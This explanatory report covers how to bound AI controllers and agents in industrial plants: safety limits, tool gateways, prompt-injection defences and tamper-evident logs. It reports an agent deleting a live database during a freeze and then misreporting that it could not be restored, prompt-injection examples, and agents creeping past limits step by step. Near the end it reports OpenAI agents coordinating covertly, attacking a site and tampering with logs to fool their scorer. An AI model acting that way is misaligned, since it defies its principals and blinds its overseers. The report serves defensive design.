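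Luo and colleagues all worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, so their trial was not independent either, but they published enough of the method for others to judge it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats their work as two field experiments, not as a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Whether the system uses reinforcement learning makes little difference to the safety design, since the same limits and fallback would suit any program that chooses setpoints.

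### Two valves at ENEOS Materials

BCOOLER sends targets to other controllers for them to reach. Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of plant control systems, built a learned controller that moves valves directly. It runs at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which belonged to the chemical company JSR until ENEOS Materials took over the business in April 2022. A distillation column there purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from liquids with similar boiling points.

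Conventional control had never worked well for two of the column's valves. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global, says operators adjusted them about every 15 minutes. The operators were trying to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam.

The companies trained the controller on a simulator and then checked it against plant data. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the controller moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems active. Operators could stop it at any time and return to the ordinary control system.

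The first autonomous run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Yokogawa (2022), the products met their specifications and the controller needed essentially no human intervention. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that nobody had to take over manually.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had the means to stop it, but some evidently wanted permission first. In a fast-moving upset, such a call would take up time. A written rule that any operator may stop the controller without asking would remove the delay, and it would have little downside here, since the ordinary control system was ready to take over.

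ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Sakura says it has now operated for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Yokogawa (2023) reports 40% lower steam use and carbon dioxide emissions than under manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. Only the supplier and the operator have reported these results, and they did not alternate days between the old and new control methods, as Luo and colleagues did.

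Two of Yokogawa's statements are also hard to reconcile. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same model stayed in use after maintenance work had modified the plant. In a later customer story, it said a new version went into service in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two passages may refer to different shutdowns. Another plant would need to know which is right, because that affects whether it must repeat the checks after every round of maintenance.

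### From one column to a gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several controllers of the same type were working together at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, the Saudi oil company. They directly control acid gas removal, in which a liquid called an amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the raw gas. Heat from steam then drives these gases out of the amine so that the plant can reuse it.

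Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a three-phase introduction at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, again starting with training on a simulator. Yokogawa connected the controllers to its existing control system at the plant so that the plant's safety functions would still apply. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports savings of 10 to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in electricity. These early figures come from the supplier's side, and a detailed evaluation was still in progress when the companies announced the project.

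| Site | What the AI can change | What stays outside it | Reported result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling settings within a narrowed range | Local constraint check, on-site rules, operators | 12%, later about 30%, less energy per unit of cooling | Google only |
| Campus and commercial building | 12 settings at one of the sites | Building safety checks, rule-based program, manual switch | 9% and 13% less energy | DeepMind, Google and Trane, with a published method |
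| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Two valves | Alarms, interlocks, safety systems, operators | 40% less steam than manual control of the level | Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials only |
| Aramco, Fadhili | The acid gas removal process | Safety functions of the existing control system | 10 to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity | Supplier's side only; evaluation unfinished |

### How much language-model agents can change in 2026

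The Fadhili controllers, which Yokogawa calls "AI agents", are trained numeric controllers. There is much less evidence of language models controlling a running process.

*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (Bahrpeyma and Reichelt, 2026) reviews research published up to August 2026. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt conclude that controllers built only on language models have not yet been shown to match trained numeric controllers in manufacturing tasks with strict time limits and safety requirements. They consider language models more promising for slower planning, interpreting instructions and communicating with people. In their proposed design, numeric controllers handle fast coordination, and a separately assured layer carries out the actions.

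The review's ratings are Bahrpeyma and Reichelt's own judgement, and no second team checked them. The two had earlier surveyed multi-agent reinforcement learning, the "MARL" of the title, and they use it as their baseline. They stress that missing evidence does not show that language-model control is impossible. Still, their conclusion agrees with that of Ren and colleagues, who found industrial agents limited in process control.

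Honeywell, a large US supplier of control systems, has described a pilot at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais in the United Arab Emirates. According to ManufacturingTomorrow, the system ran a furnace and a gas redistillation unit through specific failure scenarios without human intervention, within defined safety parameters. In *Honeywell powers industry first AI autonomous energy facility* (2026), the plant's owner, Borouge, says the test took place in live production and showed potential to raise efficiency by up to 20%, which is a projection rather than a measured saving.

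In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, Russ Ford, Honeywell's president of projects and automation solutions, calls the pilot the company's furthest step so far from advice to closed-loop operation (Ford, 2026). He writes that an AI agent identified and corrected abnormal situations with "minimal operator oversight", but he does not say whether a language model chose the corrections. Numeric models may have chosen them, so the pilot is not evidence that language-model agents have write access to a live process. In June 2026 Honeywell launched the technology as Experion Cognition (Honeywell, 2026), while Borouge was still planning further demonstrations and assessing whether to extend the technology to other sites.

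In BizTech's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026), Ford thinks agents may act alone on tasks such as routine startups and shutdowns, sensor malfunctions, responses to weather, shift handovers, logbook updates and process optimisation. He would keep people involved in safety-critical decisions, emergencies, regulatory compliance, changes to the operating range and ambiguous or new situations. He would let agents use generative AI to analyse a situation, but says any operational action "must remain constrained by deterministic rules". He also wants companies to test agents on simulators before giving them authority over production.

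This division is sensible, but some items could belong on either side. A sensor malfunction may be routine if a spare instrument gives a clear reading. If two thermometers disagree and nobody knows which one is wrong, the situation is ambiguous, and under Ford's rule a person should decide. A logbook update moves no equipment, but the next shift may act on it. Somebody therefore has to define each task narrowly before an agent takes it on, as Honeywell apparently did when it limited the Ruwais pilot to specific failure scenarios.

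Public evidence suggests that in 2026 language-model agents in plants mostly read data, give advice and work on documents or business records. The documented cases of lasting write access to a physical process involve learned controllers with a small set of outputs. Companies have no general duty to publish their pilots, so some may have given agents more control than the public evidence shows.

### Why a few numbers are easier to bound

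Each request BCOOLER can make is a list of 12 values, each with a range, so engineers can define all possible requests in advance. A rule that no chiller setpoint may exceed 52 °F covers every one of them, including those nobody anticipated. The local system can check the rule instantly, without an explanation of why the model chose the number.

An agent with general tools can edit a file, run a program or send a message, and the effect of each action depends on the content. A gateway can check whether a temperature is below 52 °F more easily than whether a changed line in a control program will open a valve too early. Several permitted steps can also combine to produce a forbidden result. For example, an agent that is not allowed to write a setpoint might still be able to edit the recipe file from which the controller reads it. Rules for tool calls therefore have to cover sequences of actions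 and the contents of files as well as single values.

A learned controller reads numbers, so an attacker has to falsify a sensor reading or break into the system to mislead it. A language-model agent may also read emails, manuals and maintenance notes, any of which could contain text that it treats as an instruction.

A controller with few outputs can still be unsafe. Luo and colleagues needed 59 constraints for 12 outputs and had to correct the constraints during the project. At ENEOS Materials, people reviewed a controller for six months, although it operated only two valves.

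How easily engineers can bound a controller depends more on its interface than on the type of model behind it. If a language-model agent's only tool sends one temperature between 22 and 27 °C, engineers can limit its direct effect on the plant as firmly as they can limit BCOOLER's. But companies mostly want language-model agents for work that does not fit into a few numbers, such as searching maintenance records or rewriting a control program, which requires broader tools.

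## Limiting what an agent can do with its tools: an experiment with engineering agents

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the system. The customer, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, wrote on X that the agent had also said the data could not be restored. The agent was wrong, and LatestLY quotes Lemkin as saying "the rollback did work". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". According to The Stack, Lemkin asked how anyone could use such a tool in production "if it ignores all orders".

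The freeze was only an instruction to the model. The agent could still access the live database, so the data was safe only as long as the model complied. Replit's main remedy was to restrict that access. Fortune (2025) reported that Masad announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode that keeps the agent away from live code. An agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, whatever it has read or concluded. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying that the separation should "prevent this categorically".

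Many agents still depend on orders of this kind. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of the instruction files that agents load before they start work. It found that the software around the model had no matching control for 84 to 96% of the security rules in those files. An agent can also lose an order when a conversation grows too long and the software condenses it. In one set of tests they cite, the condensed versions kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints.

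An agent can also get instructions from the wrong person. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a supplier's manual. The model receives the attacker's text along with the user's request and may act on both.

### Building a gateway rule by rule

Suppose a factory has an oven that cures painted parts, and an agent adjusts the temperature for each batch. The agent reads the oven's sensors, the production schedule and the maintenance notes, then requests a new setpoint. A tool gateway sits between the agent and the oven's controller. The engineers add rules to the gateway one at a time, each to close a gap left by the earlier ones.

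The gateway first has to identify the program making the request. The agent gets its own credential, and the gateway identifies the agent by that credential, never by the text of the request, because injected text could falsely name the supervisor as the sender.

The next limit is a list of permitted tools. This agent may read oven data, the schedule and the notes, and change the setpoint. The gateway refuses every other call by default, including calls to tools added later.

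The list separates reading from writing. The engineers let the agent write only to the setpoint. They also keep the list of readable sources short. Reading doesn't move anything in the plant, but it can expose confidential data and is how injected text reaches the model.

The agent could still ask for 400 °C, so the engineers add a value range of 170 to 200 °C for the setpoint. They also add a rate limit of 2 °C in any 10 minutes, because a sudden jump could spoil the paint and would give the operator no time to react. If the oven is at 183 °C and the agent requests 195 °C, the gateway refuses because the 12-degree step exceeds the rate limit, even though 195 °C is within the range.

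A request must meet preconditions on the state of the oven: no alarm is active, the sensor validity check has passed, and the setpoint is still the one the agent read when it made its decision. If the supervisor has since lowered the setpoint to 175 °C for a delicate batch, the request is based on old information, and the gateway instructs the agent to read the oven's state again.

The agent's permission to write also lasts only for the batch it is working on, so a session left open by mistake cannot alter the next batch. When the permission expires, the oven keeps the last value that a person approved.

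When a request needs a person's approval, that approval should cover one exact change, expire after a few minutes and work only once. Otherwise the agent could reuse a morning approval that night. Shah and Kathrotia recommend logging how many times the agent has used each approval, which would reveal any reuse.

### Six small steps

These rules still let the agent reach 195 °C without asking anyone. It can request 185 °C, wait ten minutes, request 187 °C, and continue in small steps. After six permitted steps, in less than an hour, the oven is at the temperature that the gateway refused as a single jump. The slower increase gives people more time to notice, but if 195 °C is too hot for this paint, the parts are still ruined. The invented cooling agent reached 27 °C the same way.

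To prevent this, the gateway has to keep a record of earlier requests. A cumulative cap could stop the agent from moving the setpoint more than 5 °C from the value a person last approved. If that value is 183 °C, the agent may go to 185 and then 187, but the gateway blocks 189 and sends the request to the supervisor.

The cap's effect depends on where the count starts. If the cap allowed a change of 5 °C in any eight hours, the agent could raise the setpoint by 5 °C three times and reach 198 °C within a day. A cap measured from the last approved value prevents this because it does not reset by itself. However, an agent could stay within that cap and still wear out the heaters by moving the setpoint up and down all day, so the engineers may need a second cap on total movement. A purchasing agent could similarly split one large order into many small ones, so its spending limit has to be cumulative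 too.

### When every tool reports success

All of these rules check the request but not what the tool then did. In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this gap at the Harbin Institute of Technology, using agents that change engineering designs.

Wang and colleagues' running example is a cold plate, a metal plate with coolant channels that keeps a battery from overheating. The agent has to replace eight channels, each 1.5 mm wide, with twelve that are 1.6 mm wide. It edits the shape in a computer-aided design (CAD) program and divides the new shape into a mesh of small cells. A solver then calculates temperature and pressure on the mesh. Finally, the agent asks to make the new version the official design, a step they call a commit.

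Each tool can report success while the result is wrong. The CAD program may save the file with the channels still 1.5 mm wide. The solver may run without error on the old mesh and report results for the wrong plate. Another engineer may have changed the official design while the solver was running. A gateway that checks only requests and error codes would miss all three problems.

The Harbin framework therefore reads the file back after a change and compares it with the requirements. Each check can end in pass, fail or unknown, and an unknown on a required point blocks the commit. The framework also checks whether the evidence is complete separately from whether the design passes. In one run with a real flow solver, the evidence was complete because all the required results were present, but the design failed because the calculated temperature was 74.85 °C, above the limit of 40 °C.

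For a series of changes, the framework predicts each state from the one before:

Sᵢ = Apply(Sᵢ₋₁, δᵢ)

Here S₀ is the starting state and δᵢ is the predicted effect of step i. The rules apply at set checkpoints and at the end, so a series of steps can fail even if each step would pass alone. In the oven, six steps of δ = +2 °C raise the temperature from S₀ = 183 °C to S₆ = 195 °C, which the cumulative cap forbids.

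Each permission in the framework covers one agent, one task and one set of objects, and has an expiry time. It lapses if the task changes or the risk rises, and the agent loses its right to write when a person takes over. A calculation that is already running can continue after the permission expires. In one test, the permission lasted 60 seconds and the solver needed about 91. The two stricter configurations held the late result until they had checked that the design was still current, while the two simpler ones used it immediately.

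### What the 144 episodes found

The main experiment compared two configurations, which Wang and colleagues call B1+ and B2. B1+ resembles a gateway that checks calls and version numbers, keeps the agent's work in a separate workspace, sets aside results whose permission has expired, and confirms before a commit that the official design has not changed. B2 adds the engineering rules and checks what actually changed, whether the evidence covers the requirements, and whether earlier results still apply.

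A 35-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 3.6 attempted 24 tasks three times under each configuration, for a total of 144 episodes. A third of the tasks were clear, a third had ambiguous requirements, and a third had conditions that changed during the task. A fixed program imitated the CAD and solver tools.

| How the 72 episodes ended | B1+ | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 52 | 54 |
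| Hazardous commit | 16 | 0 |
| Handed to a person | 4 | 18 |

The model completed all the clear tasks under both configurations without making an unsafe request. On the other tasks, it made 16 fewer hazardous commits under B2 than under B1+, handed over 14 more tasks and completed two more. B2 blocked all 64 unsafe requests, while B1+ blocked 12 of 28. The model probably made more unsafe requests under B2 because each refusal gave it another turn to try. It also used more than twice as many tokens under B2. Tokens are the units of text for which model providers usually charge.

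In the 18 handovers under B2, the software passed the task to a person because the model had used up its six turns, not because the model had recognised its own uncertainty. Wang and colleagues did not evaluate what happened after the handovers. A person might have finished the task correctly, or approved the change that B2 had blocked, particularly if many other requests were waiting.

The zero result calls for the same caution, because the rules that blocked unsafe requests also defined which requests counted as unsafe. It mainly confirms that the software applied its own rules. In a separate set of 29 prepared hazards, a configuration that relied on the tools' success messages accepted all 29, B1+ accepted 22 and B2 accepted none. Wang and colleagues call this a measure of conformity to a closed test set, not a probability of safety. They assembled the weaker configurations themselves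 and deliberately left out some checks, so the comparison does not rank commercial products. They have not yet released the code or data.

The experiment also concerned engineering software, not plant control. An engineer can withdraw a bad design before anyone makes the part, but if the oven agent overheats a batch, reading the temperature back will reveal the damage without undoing it. For physical actions, more of the checking therefore has to happen before the agent writes to the equipment.

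### Two mistakes in the checks themselves

In another experiment, the model called a real CAD program, a meshing program and, for brackets, a structural solver. The engineering rules blocked all 75 requests that they classified as unsafe. The agents made 49 commits, 18 of them for metal brackets. All 18 bracket changes were recorded as failing to preserve the mounting holes as required. In one bracket, the centre of a hole was 120.5 mm along a plate about 120 mm long, beyond the edge of the metal.

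The rules never received this information. An adapter, the code that translates a tool's output into a form the rules can use, reported a match whatever the record contained. A separate audit script passed 17 of the 18 brackets because it treated the distance each hole had moved as its distance from the edge. Wang and colleagues repaired the adapter and ran the old records through it again. The rules then stopped all 18 brackets and passed one sound bracket.

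A later prototype failed for a simpler reason. The required channel width was 1.6 mm, but a test plate had channels 2.4 mm wide. The software checked the number of channels, wall thickness and the number of mounting holes, but it had no check for channel width, so it accepted the plate into a test version of the official design. Adding that check fixed this case, but the software still does not check the diameter of the mounting holes.

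Wang and colleagues propose a list that pairs every requirement with the check that enforces it. A requirement without a check would count as unknown and block the commit. They have not yet built a general version, but a factory could start with a spreadsheet. For the oven, the engineers would list every limit from the process manual, name the gateway rule that enforces it, and test each rule by sending a request that breaks it to see whether the gateway rejects it.

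### Gateways for general agents

Other researchers have built gateways for office and coding agents, mostly to stop prompt injection. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the clearest designs. Its policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on the values in the call. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. It then sends the agent the reason, so that the agent can try another way.

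Writing a new policy for every task by hand would take too long, so a language model drafts it from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. This creates a risk, because the drafting model may read injected text too. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one, using a solver, a program that can prove logical statements. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

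A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy needs approval if it allows anything that the old one did not. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If that instruction leads the drafting model to add permission to send email, the solver detects the expansion and the approver can refuse it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted attacks. Without a defence, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. With Progent, 1.0% did, even though the test setup automatically approved every expansion of the policy. The rate was 2.5% with a policy fixed at the start and 0% when a human reviewed every expansion. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval. On a second test set, the Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as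 many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

These tests mostly used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Some later models resist injection better without added defences. Against Claude Sonnet 4 alone, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and Progent reduced that to 0.5%. Better models and outside limits therefore seem to work well together, though neither figure is strong evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who designs new attacks for a particular plant.

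*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises three objections to Progent. Progent does not protect the agent's text output, hand-written policies are prone to error, and injected text may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver addresses the third objection only if someone reviews expansions of the policy, since automatic approval would let a malicious one through. The lack of protection for text output matters in factories because engineers act on the agent's advice. AgentAM, the 3D-printing assistant, stayed within its ranges but still described a thin margin as comfortable.

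Hand-written rules may suit a plant better than an office. On the Agent Security Bench, most of the attacks that got past Progent used malicious tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules stopped all of them. The oven agent has one job and a few tools, so engineers can write its policy once and test it, which is harder to do for an office assistant whose tasks keep changing.

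CaMeL is a 2025 system by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues. As Shi and colleagues describe it, CaMeL derives the agent's steps from the user's request alone, and untrusted data cannot alter them. In the oven example, a maintenance note could supply a number but could not add a setpoint change to the plan. However, developers have to rebuild the agent around this design, and the rebuilt agent completes fewer tasks. The drop would be greatest in work where the agent has to discover the next step from what it reads, such as finding a fault.

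Some systems instead label each piece of data by how far to trust it, and check the labels before the agent acts. Shah and Kathrotia report that one of them, RTBAS, stopped every targeted attack on AgentDojo, though it kept the agent from completing a few tasks. However, an "untrusted" label can spread too far. If the software condenses ten trusted readings and one supplier's email into a single summary, the whole summary may be labelled untrusted, so the agent can no longer act on it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising the two kinds of data separately. They also point to MetaPermit and IntentCap, in which a model only extracts facts about a request and fixed rules decide whether to allow it.

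None of these tests involved a factory, where the designs would need additions. Progent can restrict a temperature to between 170 and 200 °C, but its conditions refer only to the values in the current call. Limiting changes to 2 °C in 10 minutes, or 5 °C in total, requires a gateway that keeps a history of changes. Progent also would not have detected that a permitted CAD call left the channels at their old width. The hazards in the Harbin episodes came from unclear requirements and outdated information, not from an attacker, so a defence against injection does not address them.

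### Do strict limits make agents useless?

The experiments give little support to the idea that limits generally make an agent less useful. B2 had far more rules than B1+ and completed two more tasks. The objection is fair when limits are badly designed, since an agent that has to ask permission for everything saves nobody any work.

Wang and colleagues also ran the 24 tasks with a scripted agent in place of the language model. It completed 69 of 72 episodes under B2 but only 42 under B1+, where the other 30 ended in hazardous commits. The script did better under the stricter rules because a refusal showed what was missing, so it could supply that and try again. In another test, the software put the language model's first request on hold in 16 runs under B2. The model supplied the missing evidence within two turns in 14 of them. The other two involved a problem it could not solve, and the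 software passed them to a person.

Where a limit applies also matters. Replit separates databases, so the agent can change anything in the development copy. Both Harbin configurations likewise let the agent experiment in its own workspace and reserve the strict checks for the official design. An oven agent could try any temperature on a simulator.

Strict limits delay sound designs when data is often missing. Wang and colleagues tested sound designs that needed four pieces of information, each of which had a 20% chance of being unavailable. The software put 55.5% of the designs on hold, close to the 59% expected if the gaps were independent (1 − 0.8⁴). Every hold cleared once the data returned. When the team let missing data count as a pass, the software accepted 48 of 200 hazardous designs. A plant with this problem should repair its data connections before it considers looser rules.

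The objection is most convincing when requirements are unclear. Under B2, the model handed over 11 of the 24 episodes with ambiguous requirements. If the requirement was unclear, a human engineer would have had to ask as well, so the handover wasted little time. If the rules were too narrow, the agent wasted somebody's time. A factory can tell the two cases apart by reviewing its refusals every month. It can then widen a limit that keeps blocking sound requests, as DeepMind and Trane did when they relaxed some of BCOOLER's constraints. An engineer, not the agent, has to approve each change.

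## Making the action log tamper-evident: the Certificate Transparency design

A monthly review of an agent's refusals is useful only if the record of them is complete. The record matters more after an accident, when some of the people who can edit it may have a reason to. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect such edits. One well-documented design is Certificate Transparency, which lets people check public logs of website certificates without having to trust whoever runs them.

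### What an investigator needs

Suppose the oven is at 187 °C and the agent requests 189 °C. The 5-degree cap sends the request to the shift supervisor, who approves it. Half an hour later the paint has burnt. To find out why, an investigator needs a record like this one:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:32:07, from the gateway's clock | The order of events |
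| Agent and model version | Oven agent, model release 4.2 | Whether the trouble began with an update |
| Sensor values and validity | 186.8 and 187.1 °C, validity check passed | What information the agent had |
| Tool and arguments | Change setpoint, from 187 to 189 °C | What the agent asked for |
| Rule applied | Cumulative cap of 5 °C, rule set 12: blocked, sent to supervisor | Whether the limits worked as intended |
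| Approver | Shift supervisor, one change, valid for five minutes | Who accepted the risk |
| Observed effect | Controller reads back 189 °C at 14:35 | What changed in the plant |

The observed effect needs its own field because a tool can report success without having done the job, as the CAD program did when it saved the cold plate with its old channel width. The effect is known only after the request, and nobody may change an entry once it is in the log, so the gateway writes the effect as a new entry with the same request number.

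The gateway writes these entries because, as Shah and Kathrotia point out, a model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. The gateway should also record the source of each piece of data by matching every tool result to the call that produced it. In a study they cite, a program instead took the source from the text of the result, and a single planted line made it miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

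Ordinary agent logs often lack the most useful fields. The same study replayed existing logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events, such as "approval must come before payment". The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. It flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

### Write-once storage, access control and tamper evidence

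A company can protect these entries in three ways, which suppliers tend to run together under the word "immutable".

Access control limits who can write to the log or delete from it. It stops the agent and most staff from altering the log, but an administrator who can change the permissions can still alter it.

Write-once storage makes a log physically difficult to alter. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* gives recordable discs and paper printouts as examples, and mentions that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Some products only imitate write-once storage with software on ordinary disks, and an insider with full privileges can get around that software.

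Someone can still edit or destroy a tamper-evident log, but a person who checks it afterwards will find out. Schneier and Kelsey say that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting entries. A plant therefore needs a second copy elsewhere so that it can recover the log if the first is destroyed.

### A chain of hashes

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short, fixed-length string (32 bytes in the common SHA-256). The same data always gives the same hash, but changing even one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

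In a hash chain, each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two pieces are joined together. Suppose the log of the burnt batch has eight entries:

1. The agent requests 189 °C.
2. The gateway blocks the request and asks the supervisor.
3. The supervisor approves it.
4. The gateway sends 189 °C to the controller.
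5. The controller reads back 189 °C.
6. The validity check on the thermometers passes.
7. The batch ends.
8. An inspector finds burnt paint.

The supervisor now edits entry 3 to name a colleague. The hash of the edited entry no longer equals h₃. If the supervisor replaces h₃, then h₄ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the chain, so the supervisor has to change six of the eight hashes.

A computer can recalculate six hashes in far less than a second, and the forged chain will then be consistent. An old copy of h₈ that the supervisor cannot reach would expose the forgery. That hash covers all eight entries, so the insurer, for example, could keep just its 32 bytes and later detect a change to any entry. Without such a copy, a hash chain offers little protection against someone who controls the whole file.

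Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that entry 3 belongs to the log behind h₈, the insurer needs h₂, entry 3 and every later entry. In a chain of 80 million entries, checking a randomly chosen one might require 800 MB of data, according to *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009). The paper's tree-shaped log needed about 3 KB.

### The tree in Certificate Transparency

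When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate in which a company called a certification authority vouches for the site's identity. If an authority issues a certificate for that site to the wrong person, that person can pose as the bank. Certificate Transparency records issued certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it did not request.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published the first version of the protocol as RFC 6962. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, replaces it and describes the log and its proofs in full. The IETF classes this version as experimental, not as a standard. According to RFC 9162, the same mechanism could log any kind of data, which is why it suits a factory.

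The log arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree. With eight entries, the software first hashes each entry, giving H₁ to H₈. It then hashes these in pairs, giving H₁₋₂, H₃₋₄, H₅₋₆ and H₇₋₈. Two more hashes, H₁₋₄ and H₅₋₈, cover four entries each, and the root covers all eight.

An inclusion proof shows that one entry belongs to the tree. For entry 3, the log sends only three hashes: H₄, H₁₋₂ and H₅₋₈. The insurer already has the root, and calculates:

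- H₃ = H(0 ‖ entry 3)
- H₃₋₄ = H(1 ‖ H₃ ‖ H₄)
- H₁₋₄ = H(1 ‖ H₁₋₂ ‖ H₃₋₄)
- root = H(1 ‖ H₁₋₄ ‖ H₅₋₈)

If the result equals the stored root, entry 3 has not changed since the insurer received that root. If the supervisor has changed the name, the result will differ from the stored root. The 0 and 1 at the start distinguish entries from the hashes above them, so that a forger can't present a pair of hashes as an entry.

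Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The insurer can check the approval without downloading the other million entries.

### Proving that the log only grew

An inclusion proof ties an entry to one root, but the root changes with each new entry. The factory could send the insurer one root on Monday, rewrite an old entry, and send the new root on Tuesday. Inclusion proofs against Tuesday's root would all succeed.

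A consistency proof closes this gap by showing that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. Say the insurer received a root when the log had six entries and another when it had eight. The log sends H₁₋₄, H₅₋₆ and H₇₋₈. From the first two, the insurer calculates the old root:

old root = H(1 ‖ H₁₋₄ ‖ H₅₋₆)

From all three, it calculates the new one:

new root = H(1 ‖ H₁₋₄ ‖ H(1 ‖ H₅₋₆ ‖ H₇₋₈))

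Both results must match the stored roots. If somebody edited entry 3 in between, matching the old root requires the original H₁₋₄ and matching the new root requires a different value, so no single value satisfies both lines. The proof is also short, with at most about log₂ n + 1 hashes for a log of n entries.

This way of proving that a log has only grown predates its use for certificates. Crosby and Wallach designed a "history tree" for logs kept by an untrusted party, and Laurie and colleagues describe their own tree as essentially the same, except in how it handles a tree that is not full.

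### Conflicting copies and outside witnesses

These proofs leave one way to cheat. The factory could keep two logs, one with the supervisor's name in entry 3 and one with the colleague's, and show the first to the insurer and the second to the safety inspectorate. Each log would be consistent with itself and would only ever grow, so the insurer and the inspectorate wouldn't notice the difference until they compared roots.

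Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They say users must treat each log as a trusted third party until there is a way to compare what different readers have seen, and they leave the method of comparison out of their document.

Crosby and Wallach build the comparison into their design. Whoever adds an entry receives a signed root and must immediately pass it to auditors, who exchange roots with each other and request consistency proofs from the log. The scheme needs at least one honest auditor. Auditors don't all have to check every root, but each root must have some chance of being checked, because the operator can tamper undetected with one that nobody will examine. Alternatively, the operator can publish its roots somewhere everyone sees the same copy, such as a newspaper.

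For a factory, the witness could be an insurer, a customer or another company's plant. It needs very little equipment, since it stores a root every few minutes and checks one short proof. The choice of witness matters more than the technology, because a subsidiary that reports to the same manager would add almost nothing.

In a scheme by Schneier and Kelsey, two computers exchange their latest hashes, and each writes the other's into its own log. If the oven's gateway and the cooling plant's gateway did this every hour, anyone rewriting the oven's log would also have to rewrite the cooling plant's log to hide the change. This helps against an intruder who controls one gateway, but much less against an administrator who controls both.

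### When the last entries are missing

Cutting entries off the end is harder to detect than changing one in the middle. If the supervisor deletes entries 6, 7 and 8, the first five still form a valid chain and a valid tree. An outside witness can detect the deletion only if it has already received a root that covers the deleted entries.

Schneier and Kelsey dealt with this in the late 1990s for machines that are often offline. The logging machine starts with a secret key, A₀, which a trusted computer elsewhere also knows. It uses the key to compute an authentication code for the first entry. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one:

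Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

A hash is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so an intruder who takes over the machine after entry 8 finds only the key for entry 9 and cannot work out the earlier keys. When the log ends normally, the machine writes a closing entry and erases its last key. The intruder could delete entries 6 to 8 but could not forge a closing entry in position 6, so the trusted computer would detect that the log ends too soon.

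A plant's log may run for years, so the gateway cannot rely on a single closing entry. It could close one file per shift and start another. It could also write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, and send a root to the witness every ten minutes. An intruder could then remove at most about ten minutes of entries without contradicting a root the witness holds.

When a Certificate Transparency log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp that commits the log's operator to including the entry within a set time. Anyone holding this receipt can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log cannot supply one, the receipt is evidence that the operator broke the commitment.

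### Why the agent must hold neither the log nor the keys

The Australian Signals Directorate advises denying agents write access to logs. Agents should also be denied the key that signs the roots, because an agent with this key can sign a new history that looks genuine to anyone who has not seen the old one. Injected text could cause an agent to do this even if it has no intention of deceiving anyone.

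In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They established that the agents had coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in a summary of the same title that the agents also tried to tamper with logs while working out how to fool the program that scored them.

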